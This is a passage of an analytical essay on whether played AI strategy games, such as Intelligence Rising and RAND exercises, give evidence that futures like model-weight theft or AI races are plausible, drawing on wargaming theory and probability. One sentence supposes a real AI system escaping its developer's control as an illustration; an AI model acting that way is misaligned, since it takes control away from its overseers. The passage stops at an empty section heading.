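# Whether the outcomes of played AI strategy games are evidence that a future is plausible

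## How an AI strategy game works and what its outcome might be evidence for

In an AI strategy game, people play states, AI companies or AI systems through a period of advancing AI. Each player takes a role, such as president of the United States or head of an AI company, and tries to act as the holder of that role would. A facilitator runs the game and decides the results of the players' moves. By the end, the group has produced a history of several imagined years that describes who built what, who made deals with whom, and how it turned out. Well-known examples are Intelligence Rising, which began at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and the exercises run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and by RAND, an American policy research institute.

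AI strategy games come from military wargaming. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) dates modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, the father and son von Reiswitz, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where failure does no harm. This definition is broad enough to include games about AI.

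Organisers use AI strategy games to train officials and AI developers, and to explore how the coming decades might go. If an exploratory game ends with a stolen AI system and two states close to war, how that ending came about determines whether it gives anyone a better reason to think such a future plausible.

### One turn of a game

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a cycle of play that they developed over some 30 games in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. In each turn, the players negotiate, choose private actions, then choose public ones, and the facilitator announces the results in a "world update". A game usually has four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The example turn that follows is invented but uses this pattern.

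The game is set in 2029. A company in State A has the most capable AI model in the world, and the best company in State B is eighteen months behind. Four teams play the two governments and the two companies. State B lacks the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model without paying to train it.

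The presidents negotiate first. State B's president offers a treaty on military uses of AI, State A's president asks for inspections, and the talks fail. Each team then hands the facilitator a slip of paper with its secret move. State B's government writes that its intelligence service will recruit an engineer at the leading company and copy the weights. The leading company, which doesn't know about this plan, writes that it will spend a tenth of its budget on security. The teams make their open moves next. State A restricts chip exports to State B, and State B's company announces a new data centre.

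Only the facilitator has read both slips. She reasons that an insider makes the theft feasible, but that the company has just tightened its defences and moving so large a file might set off an alarm. She puts the chance of success at one in three, so the theft succeeds if she rolls a five or a six on a six-sided die. She rolls a five. She then decides, without rolling, that State B has enough chips to run the model despite the new restrictions, and that State A's intelligence service finds out about the theft within months but cannot prove it in public.

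In her world update for 2031, she tells everyone that State B's company now has a model as good as its rival's, and she privately tells State A's president what the intelligence service suspects. The next turn starts from that situation, and the president may order sabotage, cut off all chip trade or go back to the treaty. Whatever the president chooses, a write-up of the game could truthfully record that theft of model weights closed the gap between the two states.

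### Types of game, and ways of ruling on moves

Games like this one go by several overlapping names. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game that a facilitator runs over a few hours, around a table or online. Military writers can be wary of the word "exercise". NATO Allied Command Transformation reserves it for events at which participants mostly show how well they follow a plan or procedure, whereas players in a wargame make their own choices. By that standard, a tabletop exercise in which players choose freely is a game.

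In a seminar game, teams discuss and declare their moves, and a facilitator or panel judges the results. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, treat tabletop and seminar games as one class and call it the mainstay of military gaming. Unlike people meeting to discuss a scenario, players in a seminar game have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. In a matrix game, a player states an action, its intended result and reasons it would succeed, other players object, and the facilitator sets the odds. In this format, State B's president would have had to defend the theft in front of the company he meant to rob, unless the facilitator heard the argument in private.

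Deciding the results of players' moves is called adjudication, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four kinds. In free adjudication, the facilitator decides the result using professional judgement and experience. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules, data and procedures determine the result. In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts from the rules but can change or overrule the result. In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators decide together. The distinction between free and rigid adjudication is old. Smith and Barker note that the German army played its Kriegsspiel both in a "rigid" form, with an extensive rulebook, and in a "free" form, under an umpire.

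The facilitator in the invented turn adjudicated freely, apart from using a die. A rigid version might have used a printed table on which theft succeeds on a five or a six against a company at security level two, but only on a six at level three. If the company's spending had raised it to level three, the same roll of five would have failed, and State B would have entered 2031 still behind. The game would still have relied on judgement, because somebody would have chosen the table's numbers before the game, away from the players.

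Real AI games use a mix of the facilitator's judgment and dice to settle outcomes. In the first, unstructured version that Avin and colleagues ran, results depended heavily on the facilitator's understanding of how AI and politics work, which they call her "world model". In a later version, dice determined whether research succeeded, with one die for each unit of "talent" that a team had put into a project.

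### Possible, plausible and probable

A write-up might cite the stolen weights as evidence for any of three claims. The weakest is that such a future is possible, meaning that a coherent path leads to it and no known fact rules it out. A stronger claim is that it is plausible, meaning that it could come about through steps that are each credible given what is now known. The strongest is that it is probable, meaning that it would often follow if the same starting situation arose many times.

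A plausible future can still be very improbable. Suppose the future in question needs four steps: the engineer agrees, the copying works, State B manages to run the model, and State A retaliates. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. If each step has a 20% chance, which many people would still call credible, the chance of all four falls to 0.16%.

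Scenario planners, who write contrasting futures for organisations to prepare for, have argued for decades about the words "probable", "possible" and "plausible". In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (2006), Van der Helm complained that people in the field often used the three interchangeably. Many planners ask for plausible futures and deliberately avoid probabilities, because assigning probabilities requires listing the outcomes in advance, and over a long period some things will happen that nobody listed. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) sets a stricter standard than coherence, since a sufficiently plausible scenario has to hold enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable".

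Plausibility may not be entirely separate from probability. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed definitions of plausibility and found that most treat it as an expression of uncertainty, which makes it close to a probability. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) recommends combining the two instead of choosing between them.

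Ordinary readers seem to hear little difference between "plausible" and "probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 people with degrees diagrams of the causes behind British house prices and coronavirus deaths, with a current figure for each. They then asked for high and low future values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on the participant's group. For house prices, the gap between high and low averaged about £76,000 under "probable", £91,000 under "plausible" and £193,000 under "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was barely statistically significant for house prices and not significant for coronavirus deaths. Each group had only about 90 people, so the study could easily have missed a small difference, and the participants were not professional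 planners. Even so, someone who reads that a game showed a future to be "plausible" may well conclude that it is likely.

Derbyshire and colleagues think the reason is that people judge plausibility by how well a future fits what they already know and have lived through, so thinking about plausibility ties them to the past much as thinking about probability does. If they are right, this matters particularly for AI games, because many of the events in them have no precedent.

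### When an outcome counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

Updating a belief means multiplying its prior odds by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds do not change, so even a striking observation is not evidence.

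Suppose that before the game, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a state in State B's position could steal a leading company's weights. The facilitator knows a good deal about computer security. If such thefts are feasible, what she has read and heard will have made her more willing to let the theft succeed, and it does in 60% of her games. If they are not feasible, she will have picked up some of the reasons, and it succeeds in 40%. A successful theft in the game is therefore 1.5 times as likely if such thefts are feasible (60 ÷ 40), so seeing one raises the analyst's odds to 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27%.

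Another facilitator knows nothing about how companies guard their weights and gives every theft a one in three chance of success. Her ratio is 1, so the analyst should stay at 20%. To move from 20% to about 71%, the analyst would need a ratio of 10, meaning the theft succeeds ten times as often in the game if the claim is true as if it is false. Players might find all of these games equally engaging.

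Whether a game's outcome is evidence about the future depends on whether the game would have come out differently if the world were different. The world can affect the outcome only through the scenario and rules people write beforehand and the choices and rulings they make during play.

How gripping a game is should not count as evidence that its outcome is plausible, though it may affect the players strongly. One stated aim of CSER's *Intelligence Rising* is to make radically transformative AI, and its risks, "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. That is a reasonable aim for a training course, but a future can come to feel more plausible without any new evidence. Perla and McGrady retell how President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and found it more alarming than his official briefings. He sensibly asked American intelligence experts to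 assess how credible it was, since the novel had only raised the question and the evidence would have to come from what the experts knew.

The test applies differently to claims that a future is possible, plausible or probable. To show that a future is possible, a game only needs to produce a coherent path to it, which anyone can then check on paper. It does not matter whether a die or a novelist chose the steps. For a future to be plausible, each step must also be credible, and a game adds support only if an incredible step would probably have failed in it. Probability depends on how often an outcome would occur, and a single play gives little evidence of that. The UK Ministry of Defence says that wargames can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot definitively predict that it is probable.

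### Where an outcome comes from

Perla (2007), in *Wargaming and analysis*, lists the elements of a wargame as objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and players. The list doesn't include a facilitator or a die, though together they decided the outcome of the theft in the invented turn. Five sources are enough to trace an outcome to its causes: the scenario, the rules (with any data and models behind them), the facilitator, the players and chance.

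The scenario put State B eighteen months behind, which made the weights worth stealing. Perla and McGrady call the part of a game's story that its designers write the "presented narrative", and the part that grows out of the participants' actions and decisions the "constructed narrative". The eighteen-month gap is part of the presented narrative. If the designers based it on good measurements, those measurements are evidence about the world, but playing the game doesn't add to that evidence.

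A game artefact is a result that comes from the game's construction or setting and not from anything the game represents. Avin and colleagues found that, as the number of research options grew, some players felt overwhelmed and chose at random or took the first option that seemed good enough. The researchers thought this was partly an artefact of the game's mechanics and perhaps partly a real difficulty that fast progress in AI would cause. But the players would probably have struggled even if real research directors would cope perfectly well, because they would still have had the same options and the same few minutes. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that research directors would have this difficulty.

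The facilitator's ruling depends on the state of the world only as far as her knowledge does, and the die roll doesn't depend on it at all. A fair die comes up five one time in six whether or not anyone can steal model weights, so someone who already knows that the facilitator set the odds at one in three learns nothing more about the world from the roll. The UK Ministry of Defence wants chance in wargames because chance is always present in war, which is a good reason to roll dice when training officers to cope with bad luck. For an analyst, though, the facilitator's odds and her reasons for them are more useful than the success or failure that followed.

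The remaining influence on the outcome is the players' choices. The person playing State B chose to steal when other moves were available, and neither the scenario nor the rules required it. If real governments in that position are too afraid of discovery to try stealing, a player who had spent a career in one might have held back, but a student who knew the game would end that afternoon probably would not have.

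## Why professional wargamers say that games explore and do not predict

Professional wargamers commonly say that games explore what might happen and do not predict what will. Zwarts and Palicka, who work on wargaming at RAND Europe, give a typical version in *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises*. They concede that nobody may be able to predict the future perfectly, but say that games can "test the options for potential futures". On this view, officials should think about and prepare for a theft of model weights like the one in the invented game, but nobody should treat it as a forecast.

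Professional wargamers have given quite different reasons for saying that games explore and do not predict, and a few have rejected this position. The reasons matter because they affect what a report on an AI strategy game can still claim after its organisers have said they are not predicting anything.

### Rubel's argument

The most developed argument comes from Robert Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, wanted a way to tell sound knowledge from error in games. He worried that "rank amateurs, dilettantes, and con artists" could stage large, expensive games that looked successful but misled the people who paid for them.

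People build simplified mental models of the world to solve problems, and Rubel calls knowledge valid if it matches the world well enough to help. Most games concern the future in some way, so what players learn has to be useful in situations that have not yet arisen. Suppose a government is choosing between a treaty and an export ban. If the choice matters, one option probably has better prospects, and an official who understands the likely consequences will do better than one who picks at random. Rubel concludes that valid knowledge is predictive to that extent, since it tells people which actions tend to lead to which results.

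Rubel denies that a game can ever be "truly predictive". Thousands of small events that no commander controls affect a war, so even the right decision can fail. He says that if right decisions guaranteed success, war would follow a formula and nobody would need games.

This last step rules out certain forecasts, but not probabilistic ones. Countless small influences affect the weather too, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is doing well if it rains on about 70% of such days. Rubel needs another reason why games can't support probabilistic forecasts, and he finds one in John Hanley's 1991 doctoral dissertation, *On Wargaming*.

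### Hanley's five kinds of indeterminacy

Hanley uses "indeterminacy" for whatever people don't know about a problem, including the starting conditions and the effects their own actions would have. Rubel presents Hanley's scheme as a five-point spectrum, beginning with problems that have no indeterminacy. The AI examples below are invented.

If a problem has no indeterminacy, an engineer can calculate the answer. For example, 100,000 data centre chips that each draw one kilowatt need 100 megawatts in total.

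Statistical indeterminacy means that planners don't know the starting conditions but do know how likely each one is. Customs officers may not know which shipping containers hold smuggled AI chips, but if one in fifty does, opening 100 containers at random will turn up two on average.

Stochastic indeterminacy means that chance affects what follows even if the starting conditions are known. A company might begin a three-month training run on 10,000 chips, each with a 1% chance of failing before the end. If the failures are independent, the company should expect about 100 of them, and about 95% of such runs will have between 80 and 120.

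Strategic indeterminacy arises when the result depends on the independent choices of two or more players. For example, two companies might know exactly how good each other's models are, but each must still decide whether to release its model now or spend three months on safety tests. Neither can work out what will happen without guessing what the other will do.

Structural indeterminacy is the most severe of the five kinds. People understand important parts of the problem too poorly to state it in the terms of the other four. Hanley's examples include not knowing how the process unfolds or what the decision-makers believe and value. Nobody knows how much AI systems that design their own successors would speed up progress, or what a government would then believe about a rival's lead. There is no series of past cases to take statistics from, and nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

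AI strategy games are mostly about problems of this last kind, although their mechanics can hide it. When the facilitator in the invented game gave the theft a one in three chance and rolled a die, she treated it as a stochastic problem with known odds, but she didn't know the odds or everything they depended on.

Hanley argues that wargaming suits weakly structured problems because it is itself a weakly structured tool. A formula only works on variables that somebody has specified in advance, but a player can raise something nobody had thought of, such as whether a court would block the export ban. Rubel concludes that "we war-game because we must."

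The same looseness weakens a wargame's results. Rubel compares them with answers from other methods. Engineers can be very confident in their calculations for a bridge, but pollsters can never be completely confident in a result from a sample. Answers from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, depend on how much freedom the opponent has. Answers from wargames depend on even more, because so many things affect a war and the designers may have left some out. Rubel calls this kind of knowledge "indicative", meaning that at best it points to what might happen and to possible links between causes and effects. Somebody still has to judge whether those links hold outside the game.

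Hanley's scheme gives a better reason against prediction than Rubel's point about small events. Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain because they have long records and a short list of possible outcomes, and under structural indeterminacy they have neither. The scheme gives less support to the claim that we must use games. Even if a problem is so poorly understood that every other method fails, a game may fail too, and its failure may be harder to notice because a game always produces an ending.

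### Facts about the present and claims about the future

Some of the most convincing results in Rubel's article concern existing conditions rather than the future. In a homeland security game, a state's emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster and couldn't just expect it to arrive. Another game showed that none of the American armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an aggressive airborne assault early in the scenario. Rubel says the agency's lesson was not conditional in the least, and he describes the air defence finding as usable intelligence.

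Anyone could check findings like these after the game by reading the law or comparing the services' equipment with what the assault would need. An AI strategy game might similarly reveal that nobody at a company has the authority to shut down a model at the weekend. The game would have prompted someone to ask, but the evidence would be the company's own procedures.

Claims about the future can't be checked this way, so for these Rubel suggests treating the record of a game as artificial military history and studying it by the method of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. In that method, a critic establishes the facts, traces effects back to their causes and then evaluates the means that commanders used. Rubel says that a list of what happened in a game is meaningless by itself, because the events were simulated. The analyst has to find out which player decisions and umpire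 rulings produced them.

Rubel also argues that the outcome of a game, unlike that of a real war, isn't evidence of causes that nobody could see. Clausewitz accepted that a critic who had analysed everything he could should rely on the outcome to judge the rest, because a victory or defeat may depend on such causes. An army may lose because its morale was worse than anyone realised, and the defeat is then evidence of that. A simulated army has no hidden morale. Similarly, if a real AI system escapes its developer's control, the incident may reveal something about such systems that no expert knew. An escape in a game results from something that the designers, the facilitator or the players believed, or from a die roll. A game can help people connect things they already know, but it can't supply a fact about AI that none of them knows.

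### The prediction in the starting situation

Lincoln Bloomfield organised political exercises at MIT for senior officials in the late 1950s and the 1960s. In the journal *Orbis* in 1984, he agreed that games don't predict events or policy outcomes, and he warned that they can mislead people planning for a specific contingency. But he thought they could indicate in detail how a situation might develop and, "even more important, why".

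Bloomfield also pointed out that the designer makes the "controlling prediction" before play begins, by deciding what situation the players will face. He thought few people had noticed this. In the MIT and government games, experts wrote an opening scenario that other experts would accept as plausible. The choice of scenario partly determined the results, and Bloomfield said that designers had used it to bias games for experimental, bureaucratic or merely frivolous reasons.

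So whatever a game indicates, it indicates on condition that the opening situation comes about. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a game opens in 2029 with AI systems that can do nearly all AI research, and ends in a war between the two leading states. The chance of reaching war by this route is

P(opening situation) × P(war, given the opening situation)

Suppose an analyst gives a game's opening situation a 10% chance of arising, and war a 20% chance if it does. She then puts the chance of war by this route at 2%. If the game leads her to double the chance of war in that situation to 40%, the chance of war by this route rises to 4%. The 10% stays the same, because playing a game adds no evidence about whether its opening situation will arise. A colleague who gives the opening situation a 1% chance can learn as much from the game, also settle on 40% for war, and end up at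 0.4%.

Bloomfield relied on people for a similar reason to Hanley's. He thought that no satisfactory model existed of how the United States or any other country makes national security decisions, so a designer had to choose between a crude model and the complex one in the heads of experienced professionals. The quality of the "why" therefore depends heavily on who is playing. Bloomfield said that games with inexperienced players have great value for teaching but little for policy.

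### The dispute at RAND

In 1964, twenty years before Bloomfield's article, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated a series of drafts at RAND in which they argued over whether crisis games had any value as research. In these games, teams play governments in a confrontation. Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, had developed them at RAND in the 1950s with some help from Jones. Levine later republished the drafts in *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the arguments were still relevant.

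The Cold War made crisis games attractive. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the exchange, explains that two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, that a crisis would be short and that top leaders would handle it themselves, so a small group could represent most of what mattered. Nuclear weapons were also so new that earlier wars seemed a poor guide. AI strategy games are about something equally new, but they usually include companies as well as states and cover years instead of days, so they have to leave out much more.

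Levine feared that playing one plausible scenario would make it seem probable, because players come to see it as more real than the scenarios they didn't play. He also objected to "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from present events, and "ersatz people", meaning players who aren't like the leaders they represent. He thought both biased games so much that the games weren't even a good source of hypotheses. He expected people to use the results as evidence whether or not they had any value as evidence, and saw a "substantial chance" that readers would take a game result as a confirmed policy conclusion if a report's wording allowed it.

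Schelling answered that players in a game can really misread each other, bluff, bargain and make threats the other side doesn't understand, which a single analyst can't do alone. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. Suppose State A's leading company halts a training run because of a safety problem and doesn't announce it. An analyst writing the story alone knows why the run stopped, and has to decide whether State B will suspect a secret breakthrough. In a game, the people playing State B don't know why it stopped, so any suspicion they have is real.

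He compared this to a picture with a hidden face. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to someone else. In a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) discusses, Schelling made the related point that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however imaginative they are.

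Jones defended the scenarios. He said designers could get plausible and "not improbable" situations three or four years ahead by starting from the day's newspapers and adding only "tomorrow's equipment". He expected the disputes between Israel and the Arab states, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, to last, and they did. He said he could think of worse methods, such as fighting the last war again, and knew of none he trusted more, though he didn't claim this one was perfect.

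Schelling and Levine could both be right. Schelling shows that games can produce ideas and misunderstandings that would be hard to get another way, while Levine worries about what readers later conclude from them. But a game that hides a company's motive can also provide evidence. If several teams independently mistake the company's silent halt for a breakthrough, the designer learns that silence is more ambiguous than she thought. The teams would be less likely to make this mistake if the motive were obvious, so it is evidence of ambiguity that doesn't depend on the facilitator's opinion. How far it applies to real governments depends on how similar the players are to real officials, which is what Levine meant by "ersatz people".

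Jones's defence is harder to apply to AI. His method holds the politics roughly constant and adds new equipment whose effects the designers more or less understand. In an AI strategy game, the new equipment is the AI, and it is the main unknown. Designers can base the rivalry between the United States and China on current news, but they do not know what an AI system of 2032 will be able to do or how it will behave.

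Two decades later, in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985), Jones described games as a way to build up "synthetic history" for later analysis. He thanked colleagues who distrusted gaming for reminding him that its limits "must always be acknowledged". He admitted that the usefulness of games was hard to measure, but said their continued use strongly suggested that people found them useful. Continued use is weak support for the conclusions people draw from games. Organisations might keep running games because they train staff well or bring the right people together, even if the outcomes were no guide to the future.

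### Dupuy's question and Perla's change of mind

The best-known challenge to the profession's position came from outside RAND, from Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel and military historian. Woodford's *Perla On Dupuy* quotes a 2017 speech in which Peter Perla recalled a short conversation with Dupuy in the early 1990s, at one of the first Connections wargaming conferences. When Dupuy said something about wargames being predictive, Perla objected that "we can't even predict the outcome of a Super Bowl game", let alone a battle. Dupuy seemed surprised and asked, if that was true, "what are we doing? What's the point?"

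Perla used to say that wargamers develop insights, identify issues and raise questions. He later called these his stock answers and said he had been "pretty dogmatic in those days".

The Super Bowl is a poor example for Perla's side, because bookmakers offer informative odds on it every year even though nobody can be sure who will win. They can do so because the rules are fixed and they have the results of many earlier games. Dupuy's followers have tried to give the study of war a similar record. The Dupuy Institute's *Peter Perla on Prediction* mentions databases of some 1,200 battles since 1600 and more than 100 insurgencies since the Second World War. In the same speech, Perla quoted the game designer Jim Dunnigan's advice that anyone who wants a wargame to predict the future should make sure it can predict the past.

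AI strategy games can't fully meet Dunnigan's test, because there is no historical record of transitions to advanced AI to compare them with. Designers could still test parts of a game, for instance by checking whether its rules on export controls reproduce what earlier controls did to chip supplies, or whether a facilitator's odds for thefts fit the record of industrial espionage. They couldn't test the parts that deal with what is new about advanced AI.

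By the end of the 2017 speech, Perla had come much closer to Dupuy's view. He said wargamers play games "to help us all make more accurate predictions" by combining their knowledge, experience and creativity, so that they can make better decisions. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, said this seemed different from what Perla used to say.

In this version, people make the predictions and the game helps them. An official might go into a game thinking that State B would never risk stealing a model, watch a capable colleague decide to do it within an hour, and raise her estimate of how likely a theft is. She would not treat the game's ending as her forecast. Rubel's claim that valid knowledge is predictive "to that extent" is nearly the same, so he disagrees with Perla's later work less than he appears to.

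Perla's new position needs evidence that his old one didn't, because whether games make people's predictions more accurate is a factual question. To answer it, organisers would have to ask players for probabilities before and after a game and compare both sets with what later happened. A notetaker's record, *Peter Perla Final Keynote Speach* (2017), includes the argument that games are accurate because they include human factors and human decisions. This is a reason to hope that games would pass such a test, but players can also become more confident in a mistaken view, particularly if Levine was right about how real a played scenario comes to feel.

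### What the slogan permits

The slogan that games explore and do not predict clearly allows a write-up to say that a state could close an AI gap by stealing model weights. It also clearly rules out calling the theft probable on the grounds that it happened in the game. It is less clear whether the write-up can call the theft plausible, because wargamers use that word freely and the slogan doesn't mention it.

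A group can explore an implausible future, such as one in which every computer chip stops working tomorrow, but professional wargamers ask for plausibility too. In 2017 a working group that included Hanley and Perla met to discuss what makes games valid. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) lists "a plausible scenario" among the features of useful games. Bloomfield's experts also wrote their scenarios to be plausible. In the free-form games that Jones describes, the control group rules on each move by judging what would be likely if the situation were real.

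Organisers put plausibility into a game, first when they write the scenario and then when they make rulings. Each ruling is a small conditional prediction. A write-up that calls the ending plausible may only repeat the organisers' judgement. The claim is better supported if, for example, a player who once ran security at an AI company had the chance to explain why a theft in the game couldn't work and raised no objection.

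The profession's usual validity checks don't establish whether a game's outcome is evidence that a future is plausible. Downes-Martin and colleagues used a working definition on which a game is valid if its objectives suit gaming and drive the design, people play it as designed, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts it as valid. They rightly called these conditions necessary but insufficient, because a game could meet all of them and still produce an outcome with a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that the outcome was equally likely whether or not the future was plausible.

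The slogan also separates plausibility from probability too sharply. Suppose a future needs four steps. An analyst gives three of them a 60% chance each and the fourth 20%, so she puts the whole sequence at about 4.3%. During a game, an expert player gives good reasons why the fourth step is easier than it looks, and the analyst raises her estimate for it to 40%. The future now seems more plausible to her, and her estimate of its probability has doubled to about 8.6%. Organisers can reasonably refuse to infer a probability from how a game ends. But if they say that a game made a future more plausible, they are also saying that people should think it more likely than before, perhaps only slightly.

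Levine's fear that games would make the plausible seem probable fits the finding by Derbyshire and colleagues that people barely distinguish the two words, so a disclaimer at the front of a report may not do much good. The slogan that games explore and do not predict can even make overclaiming easier, because it lets organisers claim foresight if events follow the game and say they were only exploring if events don't. Organisers who want readers to treat an outcome as evidence could give up that protection by writing down, before play starts, what they expect to happen and which results would change their minds.

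## What AI strategy games have reported and how much the rules supplied

Three programmes have published enough about their AI strategy games for readers to see where the results came from. Intelligence Rising draws lessons about AI races from dozens of games. The AI Futures Project runs an exercise that begins partway through its own published scenario. RAND gives officials and analysts a ready-made crisis and records what they wish they had prepared. The organisers' claims vary widely in strength, and some of their results depend much more on the rules than others do.

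### How Intelligence Rising produced its findings

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an unstructured role-play. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge turned it into a tabletop game in 2019 and an online game in 2020. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

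The game had a good deal of structure by then. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two open-ended policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing the other teams' choices. Research moves the team up a "technology tree", a chart the designers drew beforehand to show which advances lead to which. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator keeps score of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, as well as global stability. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and some outcomes count as a loss for everybody.

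Only three people ran these games: Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same paper, lists all 43 games, 33 of which had only one facilitator. The researchers acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the game's stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly", because they had also helped design it.

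The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, and facilitators did so for 17 of the 43 games. On the form, they told the story of the game and ranked eleven themes, including treaties, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Before the three began their analysis, Saeri gave them the forms from their own games. They separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what patterns recurred and how their own views had changed. Then they met and sorted the answers into clusters, with Saeri leading the session.

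The twelve recurring patterns are therefore what three people agreed they remembered, in some cases from games played nearly four years earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly give frequencies in words, such as "most games" or "quite a few games", and publish no tally of the theme rankings. The form may also have shaped what the facilitators remembered. Several of its themes reappear among the twelve patterns, and someone who has to rank a theme such as espionage after a game will probably remember it.

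The paper's claims vary in strength. The researchers describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures, and they often limit a statement to what happened "in our games". Elsewhere they make claims about the world, concluding that a state losing an AI race might launch a catastrophic attack to stop the winner, and saying their concern about direct military conflict has "grown significantly" through running the game. They also go well beyond exploring what might happen and make a claim about probability when they call the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most likely catalysts" of conventional or nuclear war late in a race.

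The paper ends by recommending that decision-makers expect rapid change and plan for a lot of uncertainty even a few years ahead. It also recommends that states and companies cooperate on safety through binding agreements with technical verification. It advises governments to consider strict regulation before scientists agree that AI causes harm, and to work out early how they might nationalise AI companies so that they don't have to improvise.

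Much of the support for this advice comes from outside the game and would be just as strong if nobody had played it. The researchers argue that regulators lag behind technology, citing the century it took to bring car deaths under control and more than a decade of unregulated social media. They also argue that a few companies hold most of the power over AI, citing the cost of computing and the way top researchers gather at the same laboratories.

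### Tracing the patterns to the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanics beside most of the patterns they report, which makes their findings unusually easy to trace to the rules. The table below condenses their list and adds a last column, not in the paper, showing what players could have done to avoid each pattern.

| Reported pattern | Rules linked to it | What players could have done instead |
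|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberattacks are widespread | Cyber power score, secret actions, win conditions | Spied less, or spent more on defence |
| Several teams reach radically transformative AI together | Victory conditions, research progress, safety roll | Held back, or agreed on a single developer |
| Companies race and leave safety until late | Research capacity, victory conditions, safety roll | Paid for safety research earlier |
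| Races are destabilising, and the runner-up may attack | Victory conditions, power scores | Accepted second place, or negotiated |
| Teams form national blocs | Choice of teams | Made alliances across borders |
| Taiwan often comes up but rarely decides the game | Hard power score, computing power | Left Taiwan alone |
| Cooperation is hard and agreements break | Secret question about defection | Kept the agreement |
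| Government policy is slow and stability falls | Built-in "concerns", technology tree, stability score | Acted on problems before they appeared |
| Elections disrupt US strategy | Scheduled election rolls | Kept the last president's policy |
| The US government and companies clash over autonomous weapons | Weapons on the technology tree | Never asked for the weapons |
| Players gather researchers, data and chips | Research capacity score | Very little, since progress requires them |
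| Supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it | Moves that lower research capacity | Avoided the disruption, but not chosen its effect |

The facilitators found that elections preoccupied the American team and disrupted its strategy, but this pattern depends heavily on a rule. Every two turns, which represent four years, the facilitator rolls a die to decide the US presidency, taking into account factors such as unrest and the state of the economy. The facilitators list no similar rule for China, whose team they found more consistent.

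Suppose a game has six turns, with elections after the second and fourth, and the die gives the opposition an even chance in each election. The party in power would then change at least once in 75% of games, whoever was playing. The rule is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from the American constitution, not the game.

The players did decide what a new president would do. The facilitators found that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually greatly disrupted trust and agreements. They also noticed that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and treated this as "further evidence" that American political stability matters for AI risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the players portrayed those presidents.

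The finding that government policy is slow and stability falls depends even more on the game's design. The researchers say they built the game so that, unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create problems for states. The technology tree lists these problems in advance as "concerns". In the paper's example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed concerns or hostile moves between the United States and China.

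A rule like this can determine the result, as an invented example shows. Three new concerns arise each turn, and each lowers stability by one point unless a government uses an action to address it. Each of the two governments uses one of its two actions on their rivalry and the other on a concern. One concern is left unaddressed each turn, so stability falls from 7 to 3 in four turns. If the designers had written two concerns per turn instead of three, the same choices would have kept stability at 7.

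The players' choices still matter in this model, because they could have given up their rivalry and dealt with all three concerns. But the designers set the rate at which rivalry would hold them back. How much the game tells us about whether governments will keep up with AI depends on the reasons for choosing that rate, since playing many games at the same rate can't show that it is correct.

### Broken treaties and the final roll

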